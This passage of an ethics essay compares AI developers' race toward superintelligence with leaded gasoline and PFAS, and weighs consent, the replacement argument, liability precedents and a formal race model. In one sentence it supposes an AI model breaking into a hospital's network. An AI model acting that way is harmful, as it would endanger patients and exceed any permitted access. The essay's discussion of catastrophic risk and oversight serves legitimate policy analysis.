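A New York hospital doctor at the conference proposed the opposite rule, that leaded gasoline should stay off the market until someone had conclusively shown it was not poisonous. Few new products could pass that test. But the critics did not need such a strict rule, because physicians had known since the first century that lead damages the mind, and the company was proposing to spread it through every city in the country.

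Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains what was wrong with Kehoe's standard. Scientists are right to demand strong proof before they accept a new finding, because other research will build on it. But preliminary evidence can be enough to justify protecting people from a possible danger. Suppose a man checks a revolver carefully and says he knows it is unloaded. If somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can sensibly refuse even though his evidence has not changed, because a mistake could now kill him.

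### An argument in public

The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales of leaded gasoline in May 1925 while a committee of medical experts studied its safety. In seven months the committee examined 252 people, mostly chauffeurs, garage workers and factory workers, none of them children. It found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline, but warned that wider use and longer exposure might cause chronic disease that so short a study could not detect. It urged Congress to pay for more research, but the Public Health Service left that research to the industry.

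The danger of leaded gasoline was public, whereas the tobacco companies kept their list of carcinogens secret. The deaths were front-page news, and critics made their case to the Surgeon General in person. Henderson's forecast, published in *The New York Times*, was almost exactly right.

Still, the companies hid a good deal. Emery Hayhurst, a respected expert in industrial hygiene, wrote an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* that reported "complete safety" for the public. He was a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation and sat on the journal's editorial committee. Sixty years later, the journal published what amounted to an apology (Rosner, 2026).

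The companies also misled people about the alternatives. Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could reduce engine knock. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) found that he had written in 1922 about other fuels that reduced it, including alcohol blends that drivers abroad already used. A few months after the conference, Howard privately described blends containing benzene as "equal or superior" to Ethyl at preventing knock. Benzene is itself poisonous, but alcohol was a much better candidate.

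The leaded gasoline case is a reason not to rely too much on candour. AI developers have admitted more about their product than Ethyl ever did, and the public debate about AI is at least as open as the one about leaded gasoline in 1925. But even after a front-page debate, exposure can continue for sixty years, as it did with leaded gasoline, if the people who bear the risk have no power to refuse it.

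### What the lead did

The geochemist Clair Patterson was measuring lead in meteorites to calculate the Earth's age when he noticed that lead from his surroundings was contaminating his samples. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper, favoured publishing it so that others could see how wrong it was. Later work on Arctic ice and deep-sea sediments confirmed Patterson's main finding.

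In February 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on lead in gasoline because it had concluded that the Clean Air Act did not require "irrefutable evidence of harm", according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. This reversed Kehoe's rule that harm had to be proven before lead was restricted. Carmakers also needed unleaded fuel because lead ruins catalytic converters. Type Investigations (2000) reported that leaded gasoline for cars was gone from the American market by 1986 and that average blood lead then fell by more than 75%. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

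McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how much intelligence Americans had lost to lead. They worked in four steps:

1. They took the results of blood tests on 11,616 children aged one to five from national surveys between 1976 and 2016.
2. No national tests existed for 1940 to 1975, so they estimated children's blood lead in those years from sales of leaded gasoline, using the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993.
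3. They sorted children into seven bands of blood lead and gave each band an average loss of IQ, based on earlier studies of children in several countries.
4. They multiplied each loss by the number of people in that band who were alive in 2015, and added up the results.

The total loss was 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points each.

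The estimate counts lead from all sources, including paint and water pipes, not just gasoline. The figure for the worst-affected group relies on modelling, because these people were small children before national testing began. But other evidence suggests their exposure was very high. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that screening programmes between 1972 and 1975 found 11% of American children with more than 40 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, over eleven times the level at which American doctors now intervene.

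Hardly any of these people could prove that lead had harmed them. Hansson gives the example of a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia from 1% to 1.5% among 1,000 people. About 15 of them fall ill, and nobody can say which ten or so would have fallen ill anyway. Similarly, nobody knows how someone who lost six IQ points in 1968 would otherwise have scored. A rule that restricts a product only once its victims can be identified would have allowed leaded gasoline indefinitely.

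### PFAS

PFAS are a large family of industrial chemicals that repel water and grease, used in non-stick pans, stain-resistant carpets and firefighting foam. Companies have made them commercially since the 1940s, but their toxicity was not public knowledge until the late 1990s. In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) studied formerly secret company documents to find out why the public learned of the toxicity so late. Many of the documents came from lawsuits against DuPont, which used a PFAS called PFOA to make Teflon.

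In 1961 a DuPont toxicologist reported that Teflon materials could enlarge the livers of rats at low doses. By 1970 a laboratory working for DuPont had found PFOA "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". Around 1980 DuPont and 3M, which supplied the PFOA, learned that two of eight pregnant women who had worked with it had babies with birth defects. Two cases are too few to show that PFOA caused the defects, but they were a good reason to investigate quickly and tell the other workers. In 1980 DuPont told its employees that PFOA was about as toxic as table salt.

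The companies also had early signs that the chemicals were spreading. 3M's researchers detected PFOA and a related chemical, PFOS, in fish in the 1970s, and DuPont learned early on that its plant could contaminate local drinking water, according to *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* (2026). Neither discovery led to much effort to control the spread. National surveys later found PFAS in the blood of nearly every American tested, including people who have never owned a non-stick pan.

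Gaber and colleagues concluded that the companies had suppressed unfavourable research and distorted public debate. The researchers found no evidence in this archive that the companies had paid for favourable research, as the tobacco companies did. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* notes that other internal documents describe a plan to "command the science" on PFAS. Lawyers are likely to collect the most damaging papers for a lawsuit, but that selection doesn't account for a company telling its workers something that its own laboratory's findings contradicted.

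In 2023, 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers between $10.3 billion and $12.5 billion over 13 years. DuPont and two companies that had once belonged to it agreed to pay another $1.185 billion. None admitted liability. The total is about $35 to $40 per American. The money pays for testing and filtering water, and people who blame PFAS for their illnesses have to bring their own claims.

The PFAS case involved both concealment, as with tobacco, and involuntary exposure, as with leaded gasoline. A frontier AI developer that talks openly about danger is closer to the Ethyl Corporation than to DuPont on concealment, and close to both on involuntary exposure.

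### Why everyone cannot have a veto

The lead and PFAS companies never asked permission from the people they exposed. But it can't always be wrong to expose people to a risk without their permission, because everyone does it.

If people could veto any risk that others impose on them, one resident could stop everyone else in town from driving. The drivers could forbid that resident to heat a house with coal, because the smoke is bad for their lungs. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". Häggström accepts that a universal veto would amount to a ban on AI, but it would also ban power stations, buses and most hospitals. An AI developer can therefore fairly say that the lack of unanimous consent doesn't by itself make its work wrong.

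The veto could be rescued by applying it only above a certain probability, but nobody has found a principled threshold. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that people who believe in strong rights do not ignore small violations. Stealing a penny still violates the owner's rights, so it is hard to see why imposing a small chance of serious injury would not violate the rights of the person exposed to it.

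The line between acceptable and unacceptable risk is vague, but some cases are clearly on one side or the other. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, points out that people accept driving when the chance of running over a pedestrian is one in a billion, but not when it is one in ten. Society tolerates everyday risks without consent mostly because they are small. Amodei estimates a 10% to 25% risk for AI as a whole, and one company's share of that would have to be tiny to resemble the risk from a careful driver.

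Other philosophers ask what people would agree to under fair conditions, instead of what they have agreed to. Hansson doubts that this helps, because people would still differ in their attitudes to risk. For example, a dying patient and a healthy teenager could both think carefully about AI and want very different things.

Consent matters even if a veto is impossible. Hansson imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The only person who can repair it would have a 90% chance of dying. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one in 1,000 chance of dying, or ten expected deaths. Sending in the repairman would minimise expected deaths, but Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse to sacrifice him. If the repairman volunteered, most of that objection would disappear, although the risks would be the same.

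### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people and asks when something can override it. He tries five rules, each meant to fix a problem with the one before.

| Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if... | Problem |
|---|---|
| 1. a greater benefit to someone outweighs it | A factory could poison its neighbours to enrich people elsewhere |
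| 2. a greater benefit to the exposed person outweighs it | This would stop nearly all driving, because a stranger's trip is no use to the pedestrian |
| 3. rule 2 holds, or several people share the same risk and the exposed person gains overall | Drivers can endanger one another, but people can't exchange different kinds of risk |
| 4. it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage | One class could do all the dangerous work, so long as it was slightly better off than outside society |
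| 5. that system is also fair | Hansson's proposal, which he calls preliminary |

Under the fourth and fifth rules, a person can live near a factory whose products they never buy because other people live near the factories that supply that person.

The Ethyl Corporation might have claimed that it met this standard, because most American families came to own cars and each family's car poisoned the others' air a little. But a company can use the word "system" to count all the benefits of motoring in favour of one additive. A better test is what the child by the road would have lost if engineers had removed the lead and kept the cars. Other fuels could also prevent knocking, so the child would have lost very little, perhaps a slightly lower price for gasoline. The exchange was also unfair, because children absorbed the harm while the company's owners took the profit.

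Drivers endanger one another about equally, but a few AI companies endanger everyone, and nobody outside the industry exposes them to a comparable risk. The companies would have to give people something else in return for bearing that risk.

If AI cures as many diseases as Amodei hopes, someone in a poor country who has never used a chatbot could gain more from it than they risk, but only if the benefits reach them. To meet Hansson's standard, a developer could, for example, support a tax on its own revenue to pay for new treatments in poor countries, and do so before it takes the risk rather than after it profits.

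Hansson adds that a good enough reason overrides the right not to be put at risk but doesn't cancel it. A developer justified in going ahead would presumably still owe something to the people it exposed, such as regular information about the danger and a continuing effort to reduce it.

### Asking the public

When a society can't ask each person for consent, it can decide collectively. Citizens don't individually consent to the speed limit, but they can vote out the people who set it. Democratic authorisation would mean that a government answerable to the people at risk had decided, after a proper debate, to let AI developers take that risk.

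In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and many others signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and a scientific consensus that it would be safe. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying dangerous technology without the public's consent while claiming to respect democracy.

Polls suggest that Americans would not approve what the companies are doing now. Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults and found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, while only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Half expected expert-level AI to arrive with minimal safeguards, but expecting this does not mean they agreed to it. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of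 adults thought AI was moving too fast and 2% too slowly. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade.

Americans don't seem to want a permanent ban either. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters:

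- 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than people until they can show that it can be controlled.
- 66% preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems, and 21% preferred the ban.
- 63% preferred a temporary ban to having no rules, and 17% preferred no rules.

In September 2026 more than two-thirds of voters in another poll backed a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development until there are guardrails and to ban superintelligence, Common Dreams reported. People often support a policy when a pollster describes it alone but prefer a milder one when they can choose, which may explain the apparent inconsistency with the June result. The AI Policy Institute found the same pattern with data centres, where 57% wanted a ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the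 alternative came with safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and people tend to say yes when asked whether they agree with a statement. But Pew and Annenberg asked different questions and got similar results. The answers suggest that most Americans would permit advanced AI only if someone first shows it is under control, a condition no developer has met.

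Poll results don't amount to permission, though. People answer in a few seconds, usually without hearing the best arguments on each side, and the result binds nobody. A law passed after hearings would count for much more, even if it allowed more risk than the polls suggest people want.

Leaded gasoline shows how official approval can go wrong. A federal committee cleared it, so the companies could say they had sought approval. But the committee had only seven months to investigate, and the government then let the industry study its own product for four decades. Surgeon General Hugh Cumming told the 1925 conference that no federal law let the Public Health Service control interstate sales of tetraethyl lead, even if it proved dangerous. Approval is worth much more when it rests on independent evidence and the government can withdraw it. The lack of a law against a product also doesn't mean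 the public has agreed to it.

A majority can also vote to endanger a minority. In 1925 motorists might have outvoted families who lived beside main roads, and children, whom lead harmed most, could not vote. This is less of a worry with extinction, because the majority would also be risking its own lives.

The larger difficulty is that Americans make up only about 4% of the people at risk. Even if Congress approved the development of superintelligence, that would not authorise the risk to people in Nigeria or Indonesia. No existing institution could ask for the worldwide majority Häggström wants. An agreement among many governments would come closest, although some of those governments don't answer to their own citizens.

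### Where the lead and PFAS cases fail

Lead and PFAS harm people slowly, and doctors can measure both in blood. After governments removed lead from gasoline, blood tests soon showed that the policy had worked. No test can measure a person's risk from AI. An AI catastrophe might also happen within days, which would leave no time for a fifty-year argument like the one about lead.

This difference gives developers who doubt that AI could end civilisation better grounds for doubt than the sellers of leaded gasoline had. Lead had been known as a poison for centuries, and workers had died making leaded gasoline. But the difference also makes Kehoe's demand for proof much more dangerous. During the wait for proof about lead, it lowered the intelligence of millions of children, and then a ban stopped the harm. With the worst AI risks, the catastrophe itself could be the first evidence to meet Kehoe's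 standard.

People at risk from AI may also gain far more from it than people at risk from lead or PFAS gained from those chemicals. Anyone who understood the harm lead does had no reason to accept it in 1970, because cars could have run on another fuel. A parent with a sick child might reasonably accept some risk from AI in the hope of a cure, but not on behalf of other families.

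## Blame for one firm when the risk comes from a race

If Philip Morris had closed in 1954, most of its customers would have bought another brand, and roughly as many of them would have died. Hardly anyone thinks this excuses Philip Morris. AI developers make a similar argument when they explain why they keep building something they call dangerous. According to this replacement argument, a firm does no wrong, or less wrong, by continuing because a less careful rival would take its place.

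An AI developer can say that its rivals would carry on without it and that its presence makes them more careful. The cigarette companies were badly placed to argue this, because they had planned their denials together and none of them was trying to make the others' cigarettes safer.

### Amodei's case for staying in the race

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei gives the best version of the argument. Several organisations can now build powerful AI, so how they build it matters as well as whether anyone should. If the danger depends on the developer's care, as he maintains, a careful company could make the total risk lower than it would be without that company.

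This works only if the company's precautions spread to its rivals. Amodei thinks they do, partly because other firms can copy published safety methods and partly because firms compete for recruits. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this process a "Race to the Top".

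Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Whether Anthropic makes the world safer depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

The recent evidence is mixed. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's offer to outside evaluators is an example of the kind of influence Amodei describes, though critics think OpenAI has not fully kept it. But Anthropic weakened its safety pledges in February, and its main rivals have weakened or dropped theirs too. A company that leads its rivals to tighten their rules by tightening its own may also give them an excuse to loosen them. Amodei's account of recruitment is an executive's impression of his own company's influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that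 AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes working on human-level AI in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With that many competitors, one company's exit would clearly not end the race, which supports Amodei's case. But the number also weakens his case if, as the paper warns may happen, the least cautious developer determines the outcome. Making the two or three nearest rivals more careful would then do little good unless the influence also reached the most reckless one.

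### Saunders's demand for overwhelming evidence

William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning, proposes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that nobody should impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". Benefits 1.1 times the costs would not be enough, but benefits ten times the costs might be, if the developer is confident that its estimates are not off by a factor of ten. He says the developer should examine the costs as rigorously as the benefits and have independent people review the result.

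Suppose a company adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe by speeding up the field but removes 3 points by making its rivals more careful. It lowers the risk by 1 point overall and removes 1.5 times as much risk as it adds. To reach Saunders's ten-to-one ratio on safety alone, it would have to remove 20 points. That would be a net reduction of 18 points, which is a lot to attribute to one company's influence on its rivals.

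That standard may be too strict. If the figures of 2 and 3 were reliable, the company's leaving would make everyone less safe, and it would be odd to demand that it leave. But the figures are guesses, and the company making them earns money if it stays. Requiring a margin well above one is a sensible protection against biased guesses, even if ten is arbitrary.

Saunders also defines racing as justifying an action that would otherwise be bad for others by saying that it is better for the world if you win than if someone else does. Amodei denies that his Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is racing by Saunders's definition.

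### When leaving would change little

Philosophers had argued about this sort of excuse long before AI companies used it. In a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons on the grounds that someone else would otherwise do it. Glover quotes Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a lie may come into the world, "but not through me". He resists treating this as an absolute rule, because refusing to take part may do nothing for the victims.

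Glover also thinks people are too quick to say that they make no difference. In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit steals one bowl of 100 beans. The bandits later develop scruples, so on their next raid each takes only one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but all of them go hungry again. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of each villager's loss, which adds up to one whole lunch, as before.

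By this reasoning, a small addition to an enormous danger still counts, but an AI developer has much less reason to leave the race if a replacement would add exactly the same amount. The developer would then have to consider side effects, such as whether staying persuades talented people that the work is respectable.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses people whose individual acts make no difference. In one example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. Each shooter can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit replies that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. He holds responsible the smallest group who would have spared the victim if they had all acted differently, which here means both shooters.

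Parfit's rule also leaves a careful developer out of the group if the danger from AI would disappear once the careless developers stopped, even with the careful one still at work. Anthropic would fit this exception only if its own work were safe when nobody else was racing. Amodei might like to claim that it does, but his warnings about incidents at the company make that hard to believe.

Christopher Kutz, who later supported Mexico's suit against the gun makers, holds people responsible for the harms they take part in. In *Complicity* (2000), he discusses the thousands of Allied airmen who firebombed Dresden in 1945. Hardly any of them affected how many people died, since the city would have burned even if any one aircraft had been absent. Kutz still holds each airman accountable for the bombing, because each intended to do his part in it.

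On this view, a researcher who helps train a dangerous model shares responsibility for it, even if the company could have hired a replacement within a month. The view fits rival companies less well, because each would be glad if the others stopped, so they aren't doing their parts in a common plan. Kutz treats pollution by unconnected people as a harder case than the bombing of Dresden for the same reason. The cigarette companies were complicit in his full sense because they ran a joint campaign for decades.

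### An example with three firms

Suppose three similar firms together create a 12% risk of catastrophe. If any one of them left, the risk would fall to 10%.

| How to assign responsibility | Each firm | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|
| By what its exit would remove | 2 points | 6 points |
| In equal shares | 4 points | 12 points |
| To each firm for the whole risk | 12 points | 36 points |

The first method attributes half of the risk to no firm because the firms partly duplicate one another. Much of what one firm does, another would do anyway, so removing a single firm leaves that part of the risk in place.

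Suppose three firms racing create a 12% risk, two create a 10% risk, and one working alone creates a 7% risk. The first exit then removes 2 percentage points, the second removes 3, and the third removes 7. A firm that considers only leaving alone weighs its profits against a 2-point reduction in risk. If all three consider stopping together, they weigh their profits against a 12-point reduction.

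Equal shares account for the whole risk, and they can be justified by averaging. If the firms enter one at a time, the first adds 7 points, the second 3 and the third 2, so each firm adds an average of 4 across all possible orders of entry. But equal shares are a poor guide to what a firm should do, as Parfit shows with the example of a mining accident. Four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. A fifth person could join them or save ten other people elsewhere. As one of five rescuers, the fifth could claim a share of 20 lives, but the other four would have saved all the miners anyway, and the ten people elsewhere would die.

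Blame does not have to add up to the size of the harm, so each firm can be held responsible for the whole 12%, even though the total comes to 36. Similarly, if two men together push a third off a cliff, each is guilty of murder. But this method doesn't account for how little one firm can achieve alone, so it would be unfair to use it to decide how much a single firm must give up if the others do not.

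The three methods are useful for different purposes. A firm deciding whether to leave the race on its own should use the 2-point figure. If the firms had to pay into a fund for safety research, 4 points each would be a fair basis for setting their contributions. The 12-point figure measures how much an agreement to stop could achieve, so it should guide how hard each firm works to get one.

If the catastrophe is extinction, reducing the risk by even 2 percentage points would prevent 160 million expected deaths. A firm that defends itself by saying that it adds only a little to the risk is therefore still admitting to a large expected harm. The replacement argument works only if the firm's effect is close to zero or its exit would raise the risk, say from 12% to 13%. If its exit would raise the risk, all three methods would be misleading, because they treat the careful firm as one more source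 of danger.

### How courts divide a joint harm

Courts have faced a similar problem when several people acted wrongly and nobody could tell which of them caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired at a quail in the direction of their companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole injury.

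*Hall v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours* (1972) arose from 12 accidents in which blasting caps, the small charges that set off explosives, injured 13 children. Their lawyers sued six manufacturers, which made up nearly the whole American industry, and its trade association, alleging that the companies had not put warnings on individual caps. Judge Jack Weinstein refused to dismiss the case. If the companies had jointly controlled the risk, for instance by agreeing on safety practices through their association, they could share liability even if nobody knew who had made a particular cap. He had in mind industries with only a handful of firms.

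Market-share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Doctors had prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages, and some of their daughters developed cancer years later. Perhaps 200 companies had made the drug, and the daughters often could not find out which one had made the pills their mothers took. The California Supreme Court allowed a daughter to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills that harmed her.

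These cases roughly match two of the methods in the three-firm example. Each hunter was responsible for the whole injury, while the DES companies paid in shares. In 1989 New York's highest court went further and ruled that a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy must pay its share even if it could prove that a particular mother had taken another company's pills. The court wanted each company to pay for the risk it had created for the public at large.

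Even that rule applied only after a daughter had become ill. All four decisions deal with uncertainty about who caused an injury, so they apply only once someone has been injured. If both hunters had missed, they would have been just as careless, but their companion would have had nothing to sue over. In the three-firm example, there is an 88% chance that no catastrophe happens and no one ever has a claim.

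Rules that divide damages by market share would also fit many smaller AI disasters badly. Investigators could often tell from a company's records which model had broken into a hospital's network, so courts would not need to divide the damages. The developer of that model would pay, and the rivals whose competition had encouraged it to skip a test would pay nothing. Market share would also be a poor measure of danger. DES pills were nearly identical across manufacturers, but a small company's model may be far more dangerous than a popular one.

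*Hall* could be the most useful of the precedents. If AI developers agreed on common safety limits through an industry body and the limits proved much too lax, a court might hold them jointly responsible. That risk gives developers a reason to set the limits carefully, though company lawyers might advise against agreeing on any.

A suit for an injunction, like the one the four nonprofits filed in November 2026, mostly avoids the problem of dividing responsibility for the danger among companies, because the judge has to decide only what each company may do next.

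### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model for estimating how much a race increases the danger. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

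Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same level of safety and have the same chance of winning, 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it might have won anyway, and its AI would now be slightly more dangerous, which costs ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

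s = μ ÷ (e × n)

The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*, or zero if the formula for *s* gives 1 or more. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own.

Armstrong and colleagues solve two other cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which everyone's capability is public. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 2:

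| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams make disaster more likely in every row, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety. Lower enmity reduces the risk. Surprisingly, knowing teams' capabilities increases it. When capabilities are public, the best team still wins, but it keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. If it is 0.3 ahead of the second team and *e* is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Teams can't adjust their safety to the size of the lead when nobody knows who is ahead.

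However, extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take chances then, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Public knowledge of teams' capabilities can also be safer than private knowledge when μ and *e* are both low.

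*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* uses a later model to narrow the finding about knowledge. In that model, teams that learn about their rivals may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners. Public information is worse than private information only if a small lead makes victory very likely. When a small lead matters less, public information makes everyone safer.

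The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows μ or *e* for real companies. The model also leaves out agreements between teams, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest them as a way out of the equilibrium. It assumes that each team does what is best for itself, which explains why a team would cut safety but doesn't justify it. Teams also have some control over how much they mind losing, and executives raise *e* when they describe a rival's victory as a disaster for civilisation.

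### Attempts to slow down together in 2026

If no company can safely leave the race on its own, the obvious answer is for all of them to slow down together. In July 2026 employees of the leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly do so alone without losing ground to less cautious rivals.

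Anthropic had similarly said in June that a pause would hold only if all the leading labs took part and credibly showed that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October prospectus that the company would accept embedded evaluators but would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own.

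A month later Anthropic did slow down on its own, though not by much. Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", but it still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

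A company can slow down for a while without dropping out of the race. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead over China is anywhere near that large, fear of authoritarian states can't explain why a delay has to be as short as six weeks. Competition with other American companies is the more likely explanation, and the case for beating them is much weaker. Saunders thinks some Western labs would be more responsible winners than others but is unsure how much difference that would make.

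On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

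OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. When Pachocki published the company's results, he acknowledged that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but warned that perplexity does not measure what models learn during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. A developer could stay under a perplexity limit and use that stage to make its models more capable.

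In the race model, publishing these figures could be dangerous, because companies that discover they are nearly level have more reason to cut corners on safety. But the leading companies already know roughly where they stand from one another's products, so the extra danger is probably small. They also need a shared measurement to verify any agreement on limits. Publication is worth the risk if such an agreement follows, but otherwise it mostly gives the companies better information for racing.

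### Who should set the pace

Karpf, who opposes letting the industry regulate itself, thinks Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He also rejects Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks, because the government requires the bank supervisors' presence and enforces it with large fines.

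Part of the complaint Karpf made in September is now out of date. Anthropic has given up some time, and Amodei now says that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Amodei's five principles for legislation include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Karpf's worry about who writes the rules still holds, because Anthropic could sincerely support a law that suits its existing practices and burdens its rivals. That isn't a reason to reject the law, but legislators should get advice from people who don't work for any of the companies.

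Karpf is most persuasive about limits a company sets for itself. Anthropic chose the six weeks and the 14 days, and it can shorten either. A company that would rather slow down but fears its rivals should welcome a rule it can't change, provided the rule binds the rivals too.

### What a race excuses

In some cities, rival bus companies run the same route and passengers board whichever bus comes first, so drivers speed to reach each stop ahead of the others. A company that slowed down would lose passengers to faster buses, and the road might be no safer.

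A bus company racing its rivals for passengers has a fair excuse for not leaving the route, but not for driving faster than it needs to keep its passengers, or for running on worn brakes when replacing them would hardly slow it down. It also can't blame the race for its speeding if it has lobbied the council against a timetable that would curb the racing.

An AI developer's excuse has similar limits. If its exit would leave the risk unchanged or raise it, the developer is less to blame for staying than if it were the only firm. But it needs good evidence for this, and the evidence must be about its actual rivals. Saunders warns against racing one's "own shadow", or speeding up because a race feels close without checking whether it is. During the Second World War, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project once it was clear that Germany would not build a bomb. Most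 of his colleagues stayed, although many had also joined because they feared a German bomb.

Saunders wants a developer to write down in advance what would make it stop racing, such as a comfortable lead or a change in its rivals. A developer that stopped could keep selling its existing models and work on making them more reliable instead of more capable. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but outsiders can't tell when a company's belief has changed. A list of test results that would trigger a stop would be much easier to check.

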